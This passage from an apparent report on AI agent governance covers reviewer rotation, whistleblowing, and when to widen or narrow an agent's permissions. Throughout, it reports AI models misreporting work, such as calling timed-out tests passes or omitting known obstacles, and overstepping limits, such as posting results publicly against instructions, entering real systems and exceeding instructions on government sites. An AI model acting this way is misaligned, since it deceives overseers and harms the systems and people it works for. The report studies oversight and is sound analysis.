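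Rotation can also make it less clear who is responsible for a fault. If every fault takes three months to surface and approvers serve for six months, half of the faults they let through will appear after they have left. With two-year terms, the share falls to an eighth. A successor can blame the person before her, who can reply that she would have caught the fault had she stayed. The company can use the log to establish who approved what, but it also has to make clear that people still answer for their decisions after they move on.

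### Working without the AI

A company can rotate the AI out of some of the work as well. For example, engineers might review one change in ten without seeing the agent's comments. This would give them practice for when the agent fails, and give the company some unaided reviews to compare with the agent's.

The best-known evidence that people may need such practice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared the three months before its arrival with the three months after:

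| Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

The rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it.

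The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies almost doubled. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no record of how long they spent looking. The mix of patients also changed, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, calls that study's results a reassuring sign that doctors learn from such systems.

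The Polish doctors already worked without the AI on some days, because their clinics were in a trial that switched it on or off by date. If AI did cause the fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Unaided work may have made the fall smaller, but there was no comparison group of doctors who used AI every day.

The table also shows how a company could overrate its AI. Someone who looked only at the later period would conclude that the AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. But the rate with AI was lower than the doctors' earlier rate, although that difference could be due to chance. The payments company should therefore measure how well its engineers review unaided before they get used to the agent. Otherwise, it may later compare the agent with engineers whose reviewing has worsened from relying on it.

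Measuring a loss of skill is harder than practising the skill. A decline in the same proportion as the Polish one would lower the engineers' catch rate from 60% to about 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the company would need to plant more than 200 faults before and another 200 after. A team that handles only 300 real changes in six months may decide to do the unaided reviews without first proving that it needs them.

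### A rotation for the payments company

The evidence from other fields does not determine the right intervals, but a reasonable plan might look like this:

| Role | When the person changes | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | For each change, at random from six engineers | Never the author, and a second independent approver for code that moves money |
| Operator | Every 18 months | The successor starts three months early |
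| Internal auditor | Every three years | Never in the same quarter as the operator |
| Assigned critic | For each major decision | Only if nobody has objections of their own |
| Executive | No fixed term | Another executive reviews her decision every year |

The executive keeps her post because someone has to answer for the decision long enough to see its results. The yearly review gives her a reason to report bad news before a colleague finds it. The authority to stop the system already passes from one security engineer to the next at each shift change.

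In the first month of the overlap, the new operator watches the old one work. In the second, she runs the agent while her predecessor sits in and can take over. In the third, she runs it alone with her predecessor on call. Audit firms seem to do something similar. Gipper and colleagues found signs that new partners shadow outgoing ones at large, complex clients, where the new partners did not need to put in the extra hours they did at smaller clients. The payments company would have two operators for three months in every 18, which would add a sixth to the cost of the role.

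The outgoing operator also writes a handover file that contains:

- every fault the agent is known to have missed, with the log entries
- each change to the agent's instructions, and the reason for it
- the occasions when an engineer overrode the agent, and who turned out to be right
- unanswered questions, including any that the vendor has promised to look into

The person handing over authority puts her opinion of the agent in a separate note. Her successor opens it only after writing an assessment from the file. If the two disagree, the auditor can start with that disagreement. Approvers get the list of missed faults too, and practise on copies of the faulty changes before joining the pool.

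Random assignment works only if enough people understand the code. If only two engineers know how refunds work, it will always pick one of them, and the company would do better to pay an outsider to check a sample each year.

A schedule also makes an early departure stand out. In *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz found that changes of audit partner before the five-year limit often coincided with serious problems, such as corrected accounts or critical inspection findings. The link disappeared when retirement, promotion or another ordinary event explained the change. If the operator at the payments company asks to leave after seven months without giving a reason, the auditor should talk to her before she goes.

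## Protecting employees who raise doubts

A junior engineer at the payments company reads old logs and finds eleven more changes where the agent reported a timed-out test as a pass. She tells her manager, who hopes to get the agent wider permissions next month. He replies that everyone has known about the problem since the refund fault. The executive who decides the agent's permissions never hears about the eleven changes.

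### Why doubts stop early

The engineer could go over her manager's head. In a simple model, she does so if

p × B > q × C,

where p is the chance that speaking up changes anything, B is how much the change matters to her, q is the chance that someone punishes her, and C is what the punishment would cost her. Suppose B is 10, C is 40 and q is 10%. She speaks up only if she thinks p is above 40%. If the company halves the chance of punishment, 20% is enough. But if she believes that nobody will act, p is zero, and she stays silent however well the company protects her.

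Employees who keep quiet about problems at work cite both fear and a belief that speaking up is futile. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 people with full-time jobs, and 34 of them had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Twelve feared that others would think badly of them, ten thought speaking up was pointless, and nine feared punishment. In a later American survey, Detert, Burris and Harrison found that futility kept people quiet more often than fear did. A company that only promises not to retaliate therefore does not address the belief that speaking up is pointless.

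Employees' fear of retaliation has some basis. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. These were serious accusations that became public, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens to an engineer who reports a faulty test. In a broader survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% three years earlier. Such a large jump may partly reflect changes in who answered.

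Doubts also get lost as they pass through layers of management. If a concern must go through three managers and each passes on 70% of what they hear, the executive receives only about a third of concerns. She may take the silence as good news. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious fault, and that an engineer who had found one would have a 25% chance of reaching her. Hearing nothing should lower her estimate only to 7.7%. If the engineer had a 90% chance of reaching her, it should fall to 1.1%.

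Confidentiality rules can silence even people who neither fear their manager nor think speaking up is futile. In 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of using restrictive non-disparagement agreements, which forbid departing staff to criticise it. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024), several current employees endorsed the group's open letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that one organiser, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI. The company later released former employees from these agreements. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) describes a separate complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which whistleblowers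 alleged that OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure terms were illegal.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. All three had recently criticised the industry in public. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

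The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It describes a disagreement over new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs, and in August Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

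Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

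The two sides' accounts, as given in that investigation, in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | All three violated clear policies on sensitive information, more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator. | Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says it objected to how he communicated with METR, which was his job. |
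| Safety concerns | OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for raising them. | Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor agents' thinking. Balesni calls the stated reason a pretext. |
| Signal | The company had not approved its use, but this was not the only reason. | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. |
| An executive's email (Wang) | The company had no problem with the access itself. | Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening it. She says she had asked it to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. |
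| Explanation | OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. | All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. |

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

On 8 October, the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. They also asked for written rules on which outside contact it allows. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their statement that they had coordinated their outside communication with board members and top executives.

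OpenAI replied the next day that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said it agreed about monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company gave no more specific reason for the dismissals.

Current colleagues' views are hard to establish. Korbak says that some have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Among the reactions collected in thezvi's post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, former employees criticise the company, while current ones are silent. They might be silent because they are frightened, or because they think the company was right and do not want to discuss former colleagues in public. The post also says that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers,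 and concedes that OpenAI could have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself.

The motive for the firings remains in dispute. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni says part of him wishes it was just a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people. In the same article, OpenAI cites a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked the company what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers.

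Balesni and Korbak had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. In November, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR and three other evaluators, though it tightly limited which staff some of the evaluators could talk to.

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had also dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan for AI erotica in ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague and that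 she called the accusation absolutely false.

An employee who criticises a company may have broken one of its rules, and the company may also be enforcing that rule selectively because of the criticism. To judge whether either is true, an outsider would need to know the policy in force at the time, what information the employee shared, and how the company treated others who did the same thing without criticising it.

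### Where an employee can take a concern

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for employees of AI developers. It interacts with each possible channel differently:

| Channel | Who receives the concern | Who may suppress it | Protection in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Her superior | The manager, by not passing it on | SB 53 for some staff of AI developers; general labour law for reports of suspected lawbreaking |
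| Anonymous internal report | Compliance staff or a hotline contractor | Whoever sorts the reports | The same, but the details may give her away if few people knew them |
| Board | Directors or a board committee | Executives who prepare the board's papers | Large developers must send directors the reports made under SB 53 every quarter; the law is less clear about a private approach to one director |
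| Outside evaluator | The evaluator's staff | The company, by limiting contact or publication | Nothing in SB 53; her position depends mostly on what the company has allowed |
| Regulator | The state attorney general or a federal agency | Officials who lack the time or expertise to act | SB 53, general labour law and federal rules against obstructing reports |
| Press | A journalist, then possibly the public | An editor who declines the story | Nothing in SB 53 |

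SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models. Developers may not punish them for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. "Catastrophic" broadly means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The testers who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off would probably not have qualified, and neither would anyone at the payments company, which does not develop such models.

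Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give an employee who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If she accuses an officer or director, the company must not send the report to that person. If she goes to court over being punished, she has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court applying this test would look at the kind of evidence missing from the public dispute at OpenAI, but only if the employee had first made a report that the law protects, and talking to METR would not by itself qualify.

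California's attorney general can receive these reports, and his November suit against OpenAI shows that he is willing to act against a laboratory (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

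Federal law has no close equivalent of SB 53. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report AI-related lawbreaking, security vulnerabilities or serious dangers to the public. It would also stop employers from using arbitration agreements to keep such cases out of court. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. SEC rules already forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to block reports of possible securities violations. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report suspected lawbreaking.

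The European Union's whistleblower directive covers ordinary deployers too. Employers with at least 50 workers must generally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Someone who then goes public remains protected if nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Since August 2026, the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act.

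The laboratories' own policies can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI's published policy gives staff an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation for good-faith reports. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer could go to the board. But how well these policies protect staff depends on the people who apply them. In a 2024 letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked OpenAI whether it followed the anti-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

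### What the organisation has to protect

A laboratory cannot let every employee decide which secrets to share. Competitors could save years of work by learning the design of a new model, and a company that does not take reasonable steps to protect a trade secret can lose its legal rights to it. Outsiders also pose a threat. Weeks before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, police arrested a man on suspicion of bugging its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal. Secrecy may sometimes also serve safety. After the article about Astra appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist worried publicly about starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor.

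Disappearing messages put the two interests in conflict. They protect a conversation if someone steals the phone, but they also prevent an investigator from checking what an employee shared and an innocent employee from proving that she shared nothing.

Employees can also be wrong. NAVEX, which sells reporting hotlines, found that its customers confirmed about 45% of the reports they investigated in 2023. Many of the others could have been honest misunderstandings or claims that were impossible to prove. Even so, an unconfirmed report can take up staff time and leave an innocent colleague under suspicion. One person who resubmits the same complaint every month can leave less time for other people's complaints.

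Companies may benefit from more internal reports despite these costs. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) found that American companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Companies that already handle problems well may receive more reports, so the hotlines may explain only part of the difference.

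### A procedure for the payments company

The company could give the internal auditor charge of all concerns about the agent, with these deadlines:

| Stage | Deadline | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the concern | Two working days | The internal auditor |
| Answer it in writing | Ten working days | A manager whose conduct and bonus are not at issue |
| Review a disputed or missing answer | Five more working days | The director who chairs the audit committee |
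| Get an outside opinion, if the director and employee still disagree | 30 days | A lawyer or technical expert already under a confidentiality agreement |

A concern about the auditor goes straight to the director. The person complained about can give his side but cannot write the answer, and does not learn who complained unless the investigation requires it. If the concern is urgent, the security engineer on duty can suspend the agent while others investigate.

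The written answer has to cover what the company checked, what it found and what it will change. It should also describe the new evidence that would reopen the question. If the employee repeats the complaint without such evidence, the auditor can send her the earlier answer. But if five people independently report the same problem, the auditor should treat that as new evidence.

The company needs a short list of what staff may share with the vendor, auditors and regulators. It could follow the example of Anthropic, which told employees to share information with METR except in categories such as model architecture. Anyone who is unsure should be able to ask the security team and get a written answer within one working day. Conversations with outside experts should take place on a recorded channel, so either side can later show what the company authorised. These rules must not require staff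 to get permission before contacting a regulator.

Raising a concern does not excuse misconduct, such as copying customers' card numbers onto a personal laptop to prove a point. But a manager who wants to dismiss someone who has raised a concern in the past year must first give a director written reasons and an account of how the company treated others who broke the same rule. The employee gets the specific allegation in writing and can reply before the director decides. The company can keep the process private and can cut off access to sensitive data immediately.

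The junior engineer submits her list of eleven changes. The auditor asks someone from another team to rerun the tests with more time, and nine pass. The other two reveal faults in live code that have not yet affected a customer. On the eighth working day, the engineer receives the results and a promise that the agent will report timed-out tests as failures. Her manager was right that the problem was common knowledge, but no one had measured how often it happened.

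## Extending, narrowing and restoring an AI system's permissions

The payments company promised its junior engineer that the agent would report timed-out tests as failures, and the vendor's next version does. The rule that both camps signed requires the company to reconsider, with each new version, whether the agent may approve changes to help pages and internal tools on its own. The company repeats its test, and this time the agent passes six faulty changes out of 3,000, within the limit of eight. It misses only two more faults when it has no sign that anyone will check its work.

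Although the agent has earned the permission, the executive still has to decide how quickly to grant it and what would make her take it back.

### A ladder of permissions

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. Four are enough for the payments company:

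| Level | What happens to a help-page change | Evidence needed to reach this level |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | The agent comments, and an engineer reviews and approves the change. | The vendor's test results and a trial on old changes |
| Act with approval | The agent prepares an approval, which takes effect when an engineer confirms it. | 300 of the agent's test reports, checked against the real results, with no misstatement |
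| Act with later review | The agent's approval takes effect at once, and an engineer reviews the change within one working day. | At most 8 faulty changes passed out of 3,000, fewer than ten extra misses when unobserved, and a rehearsed way to undo a change |
| Act alone | The agent's approval takes effect at once, and engineers review one change in ten. | 600 changes under later review with no faulty approval |

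Each level of permission requires different evidence because the risks differ. An engineer who confirms the agent's approvals relies on its account of what it tested, so the company needs to know that the account is accurate. Once approvals take effect immediately, the failure rate and the damage a fault can do before someone notices matter more. Staff can revert a bad help page in minutes, but a customer who has received too large a refund may never return it. The agent's permission for code that moves money therefore stays at "suggest", whatever permissions it has elsewhere.

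The company checks 300 of the new version's test reports, finds no misstatement and moves the agent to later review. It may never extend the agent's permissions further, because engineers make only about 20 changes of this kind a month. Reaching 600 would take two and a half years, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then. The company would also gain very little from the last step, since reviewing all 20 changes at ten minutes each takes a little over three hours a month.

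### What forces a step down

The executive and both camps agree on these triggers before the agent approves its first change:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Three faulty approvals in the last 200 changes | Return to "act with approval" |
| One false report of a test result | Return to "suggest" until someone finds the cause |
| One approval that exposes customers' data or stops payments, or would have done so if luck had not intervened | Return to "suggest" at once, for every kind of change |
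| A new model version, new instructions or a new tool | Return to "suggest" until the agent passes its tests again |

The security engineer on duty can move the agent down, but only the executive can move it up.

An agent that fails on 2 changes in 1,000 has less than a 1% chance of making three or more faulty approvals in 200 changes. If its failure rate rises to 2 in 100, the chance is about 76%. Counting faulty approvals will therefore usually reveal a serious decline, with few false alarms. But 200 changes take ten months, and a company cannot wait that long after a disaster.

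Suppose the agent approves 400 changes without a fault and then approves one that lets every employee see customers' card numbers. One failure in 401 is about 0.25%, which, as the enthusiasts point out, is half the limit of 0.5%. But that limit is based on the security analyst's assumption that only one bad approval in 100 is a disaster that loses 15,000 hours. If one in ten is, the average loss rises from about 200 hours to about 1,500, and the acceptable failure rate falls to about 0.06%.

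One accident does not prove that disasters are so common. It is, however, ten times as likely to be the agent's first bad approval if the share is one in ten as it is if the share is one in 100. Someone who had given the higher share a 10% chance should now give it

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 53%.

Her average loss is then about 900 hours and her threshold about 0.11%. Counting the test, the agent has passed seven faulty changes in 3,401, or about 0.2%. That is above her threshold, so the company now has good reason to narrow the agent's permissions, even though the agent is no less reliable than it was the week before.

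This calculation assumes that an engineer would have caught the fault. The company can check this by adding copies of the change, unannounced, to engineers' ordinary reviews. If most engineers also approve it, putting a person back in charge would add little safety, and the company would do better to keep card data out of its internal tools.

Before the agent can move up again, the operator has to find the cause, and the agent has to catch 60 out of 60 newly planted faults of the same kind. By the rule of three, that result gives 95% confidence that the agent's miss rate on such faults is below 5%. The faults must be new because a vendor can easily make a model recognise the one example that caused the trouble. The internal auditor confirms the result, and the agent then restarts at "act with approval".

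### Why the triggers come first

If people set the triggers after the card leak, they would know whom each trigger helps. The executive would also be judging her own decision. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students divided research money between parts of a company. When a chosen part then did badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it more money than students who had inherited someone else's choice. Sceptics are tempted the other way, and could treat a spelling mistake on a help page as grounds for a ban.

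The company treats its list of triggers as a minimum, because nobody can list every failure in advance and a list might lead staff to ignore anything not on it. The engineer with stop authority can also act for other reasons. Anyone can propose a new trigger, but the company changes the list only when no incident is under investigation.

### When the model changes

A new version of a model can be better overall but worse at the thing a permission depends on. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks. Zvi quotes the card's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. A company that had let GPT-6 Astra act with approval because its reports were complete would have needed to check whether the new version's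 reports were complete too.

If the company thinks that 400 clean changes by the previous version are half as informative about the new one, it can count them as 200, which raises the ceiling on the failure rate from 0.75% to 1.5%. To check this estimate, it can run both versions on the same 300 changes. Staff need to read only the cases where the versions disagree.

Frequent retesting makes it more likely that an agent will pass by luck. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly at the company's limit has about a 4% chance of passing the test on 3,000 changes. If the company tests five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 17%. Allowing six faulty changes per test instead of eight would bring the chance across all five tests back to about 4%. The current version had six faulty changes, so it would still have passed.

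### Pauses at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI suspended its staff's access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. Some staff had been using the model under monitoring, and according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not anticipated. In one case it published results on a public site after being told to post them only on Slack. OpenAI continued to test and train the model during the suspension. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

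OpenAI then replayed a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

This was a sensible test but an easy one, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that timed out but would otherwise have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. Under its triggers, the payments company would judge a near miss like that by the harm it could have done.

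In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for its August pause: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already committed to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune (2026). It tightened its rules for Astra on 7 August, when it only suspected that the model had reached the level, and confirmed this more than three weeks later. A trigger that requires only reasonable suspicion is much more useful than one that requires proof, since the proof may come from an accident.

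Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and resumed each kind of work as it became safe. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and postponed its largest planned run. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and safety research moved to the more secure systems first. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, after the company put new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

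OpenAI paused training again in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) instead links it to OpenAI's disclosure, hours earlier, that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. The pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models. Security testing continued, with teams of AI agents searching the research systems for weaknesses.

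OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. The models now train without internet access. These are real repairs, but confidence is a poor condition for restarting, because the company that wants to resume also decides when it is confident.

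### The release OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* quotes Saachi Jain, who is responsible for OpenAI's safety systems. She said the model had improved in some respects but did not meet the company's standard for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) describes the problem more harshly than Jain did. OpenAI stopped only the new release, and customers kept GPT-6 Astra.

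OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 instead of restoring it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks later. The weakness described in its system card, leaving out known obstacles, closely resembles one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show whether GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1. Jain's statement gave no figure for the standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model got better or the standard got lower.

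### Anthropic's halted tests and training

Anthropic paused some testing and training after it disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and after UK AISI reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused outside organisations' cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model trains, for several weeks, while lower-risk ones continued.

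Before resuming its own tests, Anthropic moved the high-risk ones to stronger isolation and added a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers had to commit to closing off the test environment by default, confirming that each task was solvable, stating the limits as instructions and monitoring the model throughout. By 31 August, Anthropic's tests, the outside tests and most of the training were running again. Some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for a better monitor. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and said it had added tests for it, including a task with no permitted solution.

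Anthropic had carried out a more thorough pause in April, before any of these incidents. Its staff were producing training environments faster than they could vet them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. The company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of environments during the freeze. It rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass certification again. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work.

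But Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training for longer. OpenAI's August procedure addresses this problem by placing the burden of proof on staff who want to dismiss an alert. When its monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. The payments company could adopt the same rule for suspected leaks of card data.

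In their posts about these pauses, neither company names the person who ordered a stop or approved a restart, so an outsider cannot tell whether that person also had a release date to meet.

### Repairing trust and repairing the system

After the card leak, the vendor apologises, promises that it will not happen again and announces an update. Staff may feel better about the agent as a result, whether or not it has improved.

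In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had people classify familiar and unfamiliar items with help from an AI. After the AI's errors had eroded their trust, participants received an apology, a denial, a promise to improve, a notice that the model had been updated, or no message. Trust recovered most after the update notice, rising above its starting level. Apologies were the next most effective, followed by promises, no message and then denials. The AI was equally accurate in every group, so the differences came from the messages alone.

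Such messages can also change what people do. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had 319 people follow a robot through a virtual office, where it made a mistake, and then face an emergency. An apology or promise did not improve the robot's guidance, but it made people more willing to follow the robot again, though only if it came when the robot asked for their trust and not straight after the mistake.

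If engineers at the payments company check 80% of the changes the agent has cleared, and an apology persuades them to check only 50%, the share of its mistakes that nobody looks for rises from 20% to 50%. The agent's promises deserve particularly little weight. A language model will readily write that it will check timeouts more carefully, but that promise won't carry over to the next session unless somebody changes the model's instructions, memory or training.

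Apologies become less effective when mistakes recur. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, had people work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes. None of the robot's apologies, denials, explanations or promises fully restored its perceived trustworthiness. People can also remain distrustful after a fault is fixed. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, studied people who played a money game with an untrustworthy partner. A run of good behaviour could restore trust, and a promise sped this up, but trust never fully recovered if the partner had also deceived them. Engineers who regard the agent's "All tests pass" as a lie may keep rechecking its reports long after the vendor has fixed the problem.

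The company can help both groups by announcing a repair together with its test result, for example "The new version caught all 60 planted leaks of card data, and we have not retested anything else." People then know which checks they can relax. If they hear only that the vendor has fixed the problem, they may trust the whole agent more, including the parts that were not retested.

### The cost of stopping

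Returning 20 changes a month to full human review takes about 20 hours of engineers' time at the payments company. The burden on the laboratories is much larger. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. Anthropic's product teams stopped developing most new features during the company's security work in the spring.

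Suspending a model also affects the vendor's customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes their frustration when Anthropic suspended its latest models in June 2026. The payments company could lose its agent in the same way, so its engineers have another reason to keep practising without it.

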